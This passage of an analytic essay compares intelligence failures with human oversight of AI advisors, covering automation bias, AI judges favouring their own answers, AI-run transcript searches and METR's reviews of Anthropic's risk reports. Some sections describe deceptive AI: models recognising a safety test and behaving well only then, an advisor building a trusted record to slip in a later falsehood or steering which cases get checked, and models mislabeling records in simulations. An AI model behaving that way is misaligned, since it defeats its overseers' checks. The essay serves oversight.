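| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

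People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when it was right, but they also accepted its wrong verdicts, so on average they did no better than people without help. Seeing only the search results and quotations made people more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which made no difference in either case, possibly because people ignored them. When people saw the AI's evidence and their answers were combined by majority vote, they were 84.5% accurate on the low-confidence sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

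This supports showing overseers the evidence before the conclusion, at least on questions where the advisor is unsure, but it does not show that hiding the conclusion is always best. The AI was usually more accurate than people on the other 1,638 sentences, so an overseer who second-guessed it on those would have added errors. The participants were online workers checking facts rather than specialists judging the safety of a system. And since the AI chose the quotations, a version that left out an inconvenient document would have misled people without stating any conclusion.

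The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set without help. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with a confidence score lowered it. An organization that finds a good way to present AI advice should therefore test it again as its reviewers gain experience.

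Evidence can also persuade people through its quantity. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that people's political attitudes tended to shift more when a model made more factual claims in a conversation. The researchers assigned the models' instructions at random, so the study is good evidence that the instructions affected both the number of claims and how far attitudes shifted. But an instruction to give more information might also change a model's tone or the order of its arguments, so the number of claims may not explain the whole effect.

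Checking 25 claims at three minutes each takes 75 minutes, so an overseer will probably accept most of them unchecked. The DeepMind participants had an easier task, because the quotations came word for word from web pages they could open. Evidence protects overseers only if they have time to examine it, and without that time they may defer to the AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might defer every time, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

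### Ignoring good advice

In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In 2003 the opposite error, accepting incorrect output, contributed to two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated identification and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

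Researchers call the rejection of reliable machine advice algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues probably greatly overestimated it when they reported it in 44.4% of trials among the cadets and 45.1% among the civilians, which would make it far more common than automation bias. They counted people as following the AI only if they switched to its answer. The 702 civilians each classified five easier aircraft and received AI advice on about 45% of them, or about 1,580 trials. The analysis includes 1,592 trials, so it seems to cover nearly every trial with AI advice, including those in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. A better measure would include only trials in which the person's first answer was wrong.

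The DeepMind experiment gives firmer evidence that people underuse good advice. When the AI was right and people could see its verdict and reasoning, they still answered incorrectly about 14% of the time. However, the AI had low confidence on these sentences, so some doubt was reasonable.

People are more likely to reject good advice if they have almost no experience with AI, feel confident in their own ability, or have seen the system fail. They are more likely to accept bad advice if they know a little about AI, use an aid that is consistently accurate, or see reasons along with a verdict. A single publicized failure could therefore push an organization from trusting its advisor too much to trusting it too little.

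An overseer can leave a dangerous system running by accepting a false assurance that it is safe or by dismissing a correct warning that it is not, so telling overseers to be more skeptical is not a safe default. An organization can find out which error its overseers make more often by recording every case in which the overseer and the advisor disagreed at first, what the overseer finally decided, and who was right. If overseers overruled the advisor 100 times and were wrong in 80 of those cases, they should defer more often.

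### Skill loss

People who rely on an AI system can lose a skill even if they don't trust the system too much. An analyst who stops reading raw reports because the system summarizes them may stay suspicious of every summary but gradually get worse at spotting what the summaries leave out. Nobody will notice while the system works well, because the finished reports will still look good.

In the DeepMind study, the accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, which the researchers attribute to practice. This suggests that practice improved accuracy about as much as the best form of AI help did, though it doesn't show that people who stop practicing get worse. The most accurate arrangement left people with only about 15% of the sentences, all of which the AI was unsure about. Reviewers who see only such cases may have fewer chances to learn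 what an ordinary correct answer looks like.

The essay in the CIA's journal raises a similar concern about junior analysts, who learn to judge evidence partly by arguing over drafts with their mentors. If they argue with a model instead, the agency might not discover what they failed to learn until they become the senior reviewers. To measure the loss, the agency would need to test analysts occasionally without AI and compare their scores over several years.

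An organization can also lose a skill even if no individual does, by no longer hiring for it or teaching it. Some Israelis believe this happened to their military intelligence before 2023.

### The surprise attack of October 7, 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed 1,200 people and took another 251 hostage, according to the Israeli figures in Krämer (2025), *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*. Critics have blamed both a fixed belief that Hamas did not want a major war and too much faith in technology. The evidence for the fixed belief is much stronger.

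Israel had obtained Hamas's plan of attack. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, learned of a plan as early as 2018 but did not consider it a realistic threat. Military Intelligence obtained a more detailed version, known as "Jericho Wall", in May 2022. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, most of the senior officers who discussed it thought it described the forces Hamas hoped to build, not an attack it might soon launch. Witnesses told a review committee that only two or three fairly junior members of Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry it out.

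The officers' language and scenarios made the plan easier to dismiss. In November 2022, a summary of a conference at the army's Southern Command gave a large above-ground assault one page out of about 60 and called it a "raid", not an "invasion". The command's most extreme scenarios for a surprise attack had six to eight crossing points and several dozen attackers. In the actual attack, thousands crossed at more than 100 points. An officer who started from several dozen could have multiplied the number by ten and still fallen far short. These mistakes, which did not require AI, look like framing and anchoring, although such signs are easy to find in hindsight.

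The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that for years nobody had challenged the assessment of Hamas or discussed "what if we're wrong?" Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that the inquiry also found intelligence staff had become less familiar with the enemy's culture, religion, language and history. A later panel, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, reviewed the army's investigations and named six main causes. The six, as listed by Israel National News, include a mistaken conception of Hamas, inadequate intelligence, a failure to deal with Jericho Wall and a flawed organizational culture. Reliance on technology is not listed separately.

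Roni Numa, the retired general in charge of the Jericho Wall review, has made the most specific official criticism of technology. In July 2026, he said he had been shocked to find "very serious people" in the units who believed that speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). A transcript may lose what a listener who knows the culture would notice. If units stopped relying on such listeners, that would be a clear example of an organization losing a skill. But Numa spoke at a public event while the review was still under way, and his remarks do not establish that a specialist would have heard a warning that the software missed.

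Krämer quotes the Israeli journalist Yossi Yehoshua, who wrote that the whole leadership had become "addicted" to intelligence from advanced technology. The Media Line reports that an unofficial civil inquiry also faulted the army for relying on technology instead of human sources. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* cites a report that the emphasis on technology weakened a "culture of warning" in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, in which even low-level analysts could brief top commanders. A Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald found that senior officers had begun arguing years before the attack about whether the focus on AI was weakening Israeli intelligence.

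But technology cannot easily explain why officers who had the plan did not believe it. In Milshtein (2026), *50 years and one day*, the historian Uri Bar-Joseph instead blames "intolerable conformity" at the top of the military. In 1973, many people inside Military Intelligence warned of war and its chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Jones and Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, argue that the agencies deferred to mistaken assumptions and short-sighted priorities set by the prime minister's office. They also discuss an over-reliance on technical intelligence. The explanations are compatible, because an agency that wants to believe its government's policy is working may welcome sensor data showing a quiet border.

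Israel has not yet held an inquiry that could weigh these explanations against each other. The Jericho Wall review covers only military officials, so it cannot establish what political leaders knew or encouraged. Tamir Hayman, a former head of Military Intelligence, said in March 2025 that the army's investigations explained much of what happened but not why. Three years after the attack, there was still no state commission of inquiry. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports critics' warnings that further delay makes it more likely that evidence will be lost and testimony confused.

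None of these findings shows that an AI system advised officers that Hamas would not attack, so October 7 is a poor example of people obeying a machine. It is better evidence that people can explain away even a detailed warning once they are sure what an opponent wants. The concern about lost expertise is more tentative, but an agency could test it before replacing its specialists. It could give recordings to Arabic experts and the software's transcripts of them to other analysts, then compare what each group noticed.

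## Advisors that assess their own work

The misjudgments described so far were mostly about other people, such as a foreign leader or an armed group, but advisors sometimes have to judge their own plan or performance. This is routine in AI oversight, because companies report on the safety of models they want to use or sell, and they have AI do part of the assessing. Two American episodes from the 1960s show how such assessments go wrong.

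### The Bay of Pigs, April 1961

On April 17, 1961, about 1,500 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, hoping to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. Janis later made the invasion a leading example of groupthink. But in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*, the CIA's own inspector general, Kirkpatrick (1961), had already identified a simpler fault: the people planning the invasion had also interpreted the intelligence about its chances.

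The branch running the operation already had an intelligence section, but the branch chief created a second unit of four officers and put it under the Marine colonel who was planning the landing. This unit interpreted reports from across the government for the invasion plans. The head of the older section was not allowed into the war room, invited to staff meetings or cleared to see aerial photographs. In the final weeks, his staff could not read the planners' incoming cables.

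The branch concluded that the landing could and would set off an uprising. The plan depended on one because it was originally meant to support guerrillas already fighting in Cuba, and Castro's police had made them ineffective. The United States estimated that Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000, or about 155 men for every invader.

Kirkpatrick thought a disinterested senior specialist should have interpreted the evidence. The agency had such specialists, and their latest studies of Cuba gave clear reason to reconsider the plan. But Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, later wrote that nobody had officially told the CIA's intelligence branch about the expedition or asked its estimators whether an invasion would start an uprising.

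The planners had the basic facts. In their briefing paper of February 1961, they described Castro as steadily tightening his control despite declining popularity. They took this as a reason to hurry, though an outsider might have seen it as a reason to cancel. They had also committed a great deal to the project, which had grown from 40 people to 588 and from a budget of $4.4 million to more than $46 million. Meanwhile, the exiles were restless, and Guatemala wanted them off its territory.

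Warner (1998), in *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair*, calls the survey detailed but flawed, and mentions a rumor that Kirkpatrick coveted the top job in the service he was criticizing. That service then wrote a rebuttal, whose author, Tracy Barnes, had shared responsibility for the operation. Barnes blamed the defeat on Kennedy's cancellation of an air strike and defended nearly everything else, including a flight that brought 800 pounds each of rice and beans and 160 pounds of lard to agents who had asked for weapons.

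Warner also favors the historian Piero Gleijeses's view that the planners tacitly expected Kennedy to send American troops if the exiles were losing. If so, the planners' optimism about an uprising was only part of the problem, because they thought American troops would make up for it if they were wrong. An outside reviewer could still have asked what would happen without an uprising, which the plan did not address. Kirkpatrick recommended that the Board of National Estimates, or another body separate from clandestine operations, evaluate all future major covert plans.

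### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In 1967 the American military command in Vietnam, under General William Westmoreland, measured its progress partly by whether the enemy was losing soldiers faster than it could replace them. The command also produced the official count of enemy forces, which it put at just under 300,000. CIA analysts thought the total was closer to 500,000. Sam Adams, the most persistent of them, had worked through captured documents.

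Much of the difference lay in the village militias, which the command wanted to remove from the count. It had a serious argument for this, since the militiamen were poorly armed part-timers who could not mount an offensive. Adams replied that they laid many of the mines and traps that killed and wounded American soldiers. The command also worried about publicity. It had been presenting an image of success for months, and in August Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, warned in a cable that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher total.

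The choice of whom to count could change the apparent direction of the war. Suppose, with invented figures, that the enemy loses 100,000 people a year and recruits 80,000 regular soldiers and guerrillas. If all the losses come from those forces, they shrink by 20,000. If 30,000 of the losses are militia members, the same forces lose only 70,000 and grow by 10,000. An army that counts militia losses but leaves militia out of its estimate of enemy strength could therefore report progress while the enemy's regular and guerrilla forces are growing.

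The CIA's director, Richard Helms, eventually accepted a compromise. The estimate of November 1967 put the enemy's military force at 223,000 to 248,000 and left the militias out of the total. At the end of January 1968 the enemy attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, which shocked an American public that had been hearing that the enemy was in decline. Tet did not prove Adams's figures right, since the militias seem to have played a small part in it. Westmoreland sued CBS over a 1982 documentary that accused the command of a conspiracy, but he dropped the case before the jury could rule, so no court ever decided whether the command had acted in bad faith.

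The CIA's analysts saw much of the evidence and argued their case for months, which put them in a better position than the intelligence section at the Bay of Pigs. They still lost, because the command kept control of the definitions and their own director decided that agreeing on a number mattered more than continuing the dispute.

### What a self-assessment is worth

In both cases the assessor had a stake in the answer and controlled the evidence, or at least the terms in which others discussed it. Someone in that position can reach a convenient conclusion without lying, because each choice about which report to trust or whom to count may be defensible even when all the choices favor the same answer. The assessor's stake does less harm when outsiders can examine the files themselves.

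A self-assessment still has some value. Suppose a company would call a safe system safe 99% of the time and an unsafe one safe 60% of the time. Suppose also that an overseer starts out 80% sure the system is safe, or odds of 4 to 1.

If the company calls it safe: 4 × (0.99 / 0.60) = 6.6, or an 87% chance that it is safe

If the company calls it unsafe: 1/4 × (0.40 / 0.01) = 10, or a 91% chance that it is unsafe

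The assurance barely changes the overseer's view, but the admission reverses it. The figures are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever an assessor is much more willing to report good news than bad. An overseer can therefore learn most from the problems an assessor admits and from specific claims that somebody else can check.

### AI judges and their own answers

Companies use AI to grade models' answers in tests and training, to summarize what AI agents have done, and to monitor agents for signs of trouble. An AI judge can favor its own answers, a tendency researchers call self-preference.

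In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor their own answers by comparing the judges' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers cautioned that they had too little data to be sure of the effect. But a bias of that size could decide whether a model is released. If people rate a new model and its predecessor as equal, the new model should win 50% of comparisons. A judge that adds 10 points will give it 60%, and a company that requires 55% will pass the model only because of the bias.

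Hiding the names may not solve the problem. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own news summaries from those written by people and other models 73.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They then trained models to recognize their own writing. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries.

Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model's answers often are better. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. They found that much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when their own answer was wrong, which is mainly when an overseer needs a judge, strong models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer it anyway.

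These experiments used older models, so the numbers may not apply to current ones. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favor models that make mistakes similar to their own, so using a different judge is only a partial remedy. A company can measure a judge's self-preference by having people grade a sample of the same answers. If the judge rates its own answers 12 points higher than people do and other models' answers 2 points higher, its self-preference is 10 points and the other 2 points are general leniency.

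### AI that searches the records

Some assessments are too large for people to do alone. In 2026 Anthropic checked its test records for cases where a model might have had unintended access to the internet. It relied first on an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts, which led the company to three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company came across them only while assembling material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

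Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would need more than 75 working years to finish, so the realistic alternative to AI review was a much smaller sample.

The second search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence that Claude would recognize a different kind of incident. A stronger test would have been to hide a few dozen varied examples among the transcripts and count how many Claude reported.

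### Companies' reports and METR's reviews

Companies also write the main assessments of whether their models are dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that their known misalignment (aims or behavior the developer did not intend) is likely to do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude's approval would be weak evidence on this subject, since a misaligned model might also approve, but a specific objection could be valuable because people can check it whatever its source.

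On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

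The reasons for the conclusion matter here as well as the conclusion itself. If a model is safe because it is not yet capable enough to do great damage, that assurance will stop holding as models improve. An overseer who remembered only "METR agrees that risk is low" the next year would be basing a new judgment on reasons that no longer applied.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. Their position was much like that of the intelligence section in 1961, which could read some finished reporting but not the incoming cables. The Senate investigators who examined the Iraq estimate, by contrast, demanded the source material.

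Earlier reviews had followed the same pattern. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but thought the evidence "inadequate to establish this". The repeated agreement may mean that Anthropic's conclusions were right, or that the reviewers shared its assumptions.

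By November METR had far more access, and its findings differed more from Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets this threshold, and the August report records that it had changed its threshold for automated AI research. There can be good reasons to revise a definition as knowledge improves, but the dispute over Vietnam's militias is a reason for overseers to ask for results under both the old and new definitions.

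Better access did not give the public more to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe where redactions mattered. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers of the later assessment have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. That is probably an improvement, but they still cannot check the redacted evidence, much like someone reading the summary of a classified estimate.

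How much a review by METR improves on a company's assessment of itself depends on METR's independence, which people dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and would struggle to meet the independence rules for accountants. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* stresses that METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's first misalignment safety case. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it will contradict the company, though they don't show what it would do if it wanted to stop a release. METR has also found problems that insiders missed. It lists two three-week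 exercises in 2026 in which outside testers discovered new weaknesses in the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Independent assessors would still have too few good methods. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Accountants can audit a company because they agree on what a profit is, but even an honest outsider who examines an AI model has no comparable standard.

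### Sincere error and an advisor with its own aims

The comparison with intelligence failures is limited because most of the inquiries studied people who were sincerely wrong. The planners of the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing wanted it to succeed, and the analysts of 2002 believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Their errors came from habits, pressures and bad information, so correcting these should have improved their advice. An AI advisor, however, could in principle give misleading advice to serve aims of its own. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed frontier models acting against their users' interests, including by mislabeling records to influence later decisions. Behavior in a constructed scenario does not establish that a model has lasting aims, but it is reason enough to plan for the possibility.

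Wartime deception is a closer precedent for such an advisor. During the Second World War, Britain's security service secretly controlled Germany's spies in Britain and had them send home much accurate information. The Germans came to trust them, and in 1944 believed their false reports that the main Allied landing would come near Calais rather than in Normandy. A German officer who scored these agents on their past accuracy would have trusted them more. A good record is evidence that a sincere advisor's next answer will also be good, but a deceptive advisor may have built its record to make a later falsehood believable.

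The same difference affects how an overseer checks advice. If an advisor makes mistakes at random in 1% of cases, a check of 200 cases has an 87% chance of finding at least one. That figure assumes that the checked cases resemble the rest, which a deceptive advisor would have reason to prevent. The overseer can counter this by choosing the cases at random after the advisor has answered, and by comparing the answers with evidence that the advisor did not supply. Counterintelligence officers similarly ask who could have controlled a suspect source's information and who gains if the reader believes it.

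Suspicion can also mislead. In 1964 Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States. Some CIA officers were convinced that Moscow had sent him to deceive them, and the agency locked him up for more than three years before it accepted that he was genuine. Because these officers assumed deception, they took both his denials and his mistakes as confirmation, much as analysts later took Iraqi denials. An overseer who treats every error by an AI advisor as a lie will misread ordinary faults, which are far more common and easier to fix. It makes more sense to apply stricter checks when the advisor is assessing itself or a similar system, because sincere bias and deliberate deception would then produce the same reassuring report.

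## Structured techniques for challenging an analysis

A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure for exposing the assumptions behind an analysis and the alternatives to it. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents these techniques as a way to help analysts deal with mind-set, which can lead an expert to explain away contrary facts. DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) covers the techniques that the agency teaches in its foundation courses. American agencies began using such techniques much more after the intelligence failure over Iraq, but they made little effort to find out whether analysis improved. An overseer can add the same steps to an AI advisor's instructions in a minute, so it is tempting to skip testing whether they help, as the agencies largely did.

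### The aluminum tubes

Before the war, Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA and DIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets, and investigators found after the war that this was probably true.

The presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure found that analysts had concluded Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges largely because the tubes could be used in them. The analysts discounted evidence that the tubes were in many respects better suited to rockets, and the CIA assumed that Iraq's explanation, that the tubes were for rockets, was a "cover story". But Iraq would have given the same explanation whether it was true or false, so it was not evidence for either use.

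The National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on such weapons, advised the analysts that Iraq was asking for tubes with "excessive" precision for rockets. The center's rocket analysts later told the commission that they had not known what precision was required for Iraq's own Nasser 81 rocket, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, or comparable American rockets. They were used to working on Soviet weapons and had not looked up the figures.

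Weighing the two uses side by side could have exposed the weak reasoning about the cover story, but correcting the error about precision required someone to find the rocket's specifications.

### How four techniques work

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down a judgment and list what has to be true for it to hold. For each assumption, they ask what supports it, what contradicts it, whether it used to be true but no longer is, and what would follow if it were wrong. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organization RAND, describes a CIA paper that checked four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment this way. The CIA paper's appendix gave the analysts' confidence in each assumption, any dissents, and how much the conclusion depended on that assumption.

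Such a check might have helped in 2002, when analysts interpreted an apparent increase in activity at Iraqi ammunition depots as the movement of chemical weapons. The agencies had more than doubled their satellite imaging of suspected weapons sites, but the analysts did not know how much it had increased and assumed that the depots were being photographed about as often as in earlier years. If trucks appear in one picture out of ten, 100 pictures will show them 10 times and 200 pictures will show them 20 times, even if activity at the site has not changed. An overseer who learns that an AI system's recorded violations have doubled should ask whether the monitoring has doubled too.

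In devil's advocacy, one person builds the best possible case against a view the group holds firmly. The advocate identifies the evidence and assumptions the view depends on, looks for faults and omissions, and argues for another explanation, which the group has to answer.

Members of a red team take the opponent's place, decide what they would do given the opponent's aims, resources and knowledge, and compare this with the analysts' forecast. The mock Kremlin staff that Kent described was an attempt at this. In computer security and AI, a red team usually attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

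The analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed, has more steps:

1. List all the plausible explanations, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Mark each cell as consistent, inconsistent or neutral.
4. Remove the rows that do not help to distinguish between the explanations.
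5. Favor the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.
6. Check whether the result depends on one or two rows, and name future events that would change it.

*A Tradecraft Primer* illustrates the matrix with the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, where the competing hypotheses were a cult, a terrorist group, a political movement and a criminal group.

### A matrix for a safety score

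Suppose a new model scores 95% on a safety test and its predecessor scored 80%. Better training may have made the new model safer, it may have learned to recognize the test and behave well only then, or the test questions may have leaked into its training data. More than one of these could be true, so the overseer asks which accounts for most of the rise. Each number in the table below is an invented estimate of how likely a piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true.

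| Evidence | Better training | Recognition of the test | Leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rose to 95% | Consistent (0.9) | Consistent (0.9) | Consistent (0.9) |
| New questions in the same format also score 95% | Consistent (0.8) | Consistent (0.8) | Inconsistent (0.1) |
| The same requests, disguised as ordinary work, score 81% | Inconsistent (0.1) | Consistent (0.8) | Consistent (0.8) |

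The overseer starts with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% for the three explanations. To update them, the overseer multiplies each by the number in its cell and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the evidence that the score rose, this gives

0.60 × 0.9 = 0.540, 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135

which rescales to 60%, 25% and 15% again. The higher score is the fact a developer would most want to publicize, but it has no weight here because it fits all three explanations equally well. Ten more facts of that kind would not change the probabilities either. The other two rows change them to 22%, 73% and 5%, so recognition of the test becomes the likeliest explanation.

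Heuer's method gives the same answer here, because recognition is the only column with no inconsistent cell. But it leaves out the starting probabilities. If the overseer had good reason to start at 97%, 2% and 1%, better training would still be 85% likely after all three rows, while counting inconsistent cells would still favor recognition.

A matrix also depends on the accuracy of its entries. For the aluminum tubes, analysts would have entered "too precise for rockets" as evidence against rockets, and the technique would have reinforced their mistake. The method also doesn't account for rows that depend on one another, so Curveball's reports could have filled almost a hundred rows with claims from a single source.

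### Whether the techniques help analysts

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most detailed test of Heuer's method. The researchers gave a half-day course in the method to a random half of 50 British analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from, using 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each fact was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he came from the Conda was 46%, compared with 31% for the largest tribe.

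Of the trained analysts, 36% chose the Conda, as did 33% of the untrained analysts. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. Fourteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew a similar matrix without any instruction, which made the two groups more alike.

The analysts' notes are more informative than their answers. Training made them more likely to consider which facts distinguished between the tribes (80% of the trained group against 32% of the untrained group) and to test how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions (60% against 4%). But only 12% of the trained group used the tribes' population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained group. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the result applies to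 the method as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it. And 36% of the trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so their readers would have seen reasoning that had not produced the answer.

Other results are also discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami had already reported from the same data that the trained analysts' probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate. In 2019, Whitesmith found that the method did not reduce confirmation bias (the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes) or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports that people using the method gave weight to evidence that did not help distinguish the hypotheses, which is the fault the method is supposed to correct.

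RAND's review found more benefit, though of a different kind, in intelligence products from 2013 and 2014. Of the 63 products Artner and colleagues examined, the 18 that showed some use of a structured technique generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. The review did not test the products' accuracy, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for broad questions that had several plausible answers anyway. Artner and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with mixed results. In a study from 2000, structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. Philip Tetlock found that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate.

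Considering a wider range of outcomes can still help readers prepare for bad ones. But an agency has little reason to expect Heuer's matrix to make its judgments more accurate. Simpler methods may work as well. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people dismissed less of the evidence against their views after imagining how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. In 2002, analysts could have asked whether they would have accepted the verdict on the tubes' precision so readily if it had favored rockets.

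### Dissent by appointment

A weakness of devil's advocates is that their colleagues know they may not believe what they argue. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who played this role with people who sincerely held a minority view. The sincere dissenters were better at getting others to think of new solutions, while the role-players could prompt others to come up with more arguments for what they already believed. The studies that Artner and colleagues reviewed also found that an appointed advocate can increase confidence in the favored view.

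An appointed dissenter who objects to every judgment also provides no information by objecting, so only the content of the argument can help. But if a colleague objects to 5% of sound judgments and 40% of unsound ones, an objection alone multiplies the odds that the judgment is unsound by eight, raising a 20% chance to 67%.

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's Military Intelligence set up a small unit to argue against prevailing assessments, known as *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely." The unit still existed in 2023, yet the army's inquiry into the October 7 attack found that nobody had challenged the assessment of Hamas for years. Having such a unit evidently does not ensure that commanders take the alternative seriously. The unit may still have been useful in other cases, since an assessment it corrected would not have become a well-known failure.

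The opposite problem arises when the dissenters are sincere but all lean the same way. In 1976 the CIA gave a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, access to its files on the Soviet Union's nuclear forces and aims. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel, whose members already took a darker view of Moscow than the agency did. They judged the threat to be greater than the CIA had, and some of the weapons they warned about never appeared in the numbers they expected. When they found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, they suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one. In 2005 the presidential commission on Iraq called for contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome", but cited Team B as a warning against groups that only take a harder line.

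An overseer could repeat Team B's mistake by asking a second AI only for reasons to reject a system. That would catch more unsafe systems but also block more safe ones, and the overseer would not learn which error was more common. Asking for the strongest case both for and against the system avoids this bias.

### Techniques an AI applies to itself

Structure can improve a model's answers. In *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) had ten models try to identify the culprit in short murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark. Their procedure, PRISM, is based on investigators' techniques, and it beat general-purpose prompting strategies on all ten models, large and small. Some of the improvement came from filtering out irrelevant information, and the step that organized the hypotheses accounted for 89% of the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that telling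 a model what to analyze helps more than having it try more lines of reasoning.

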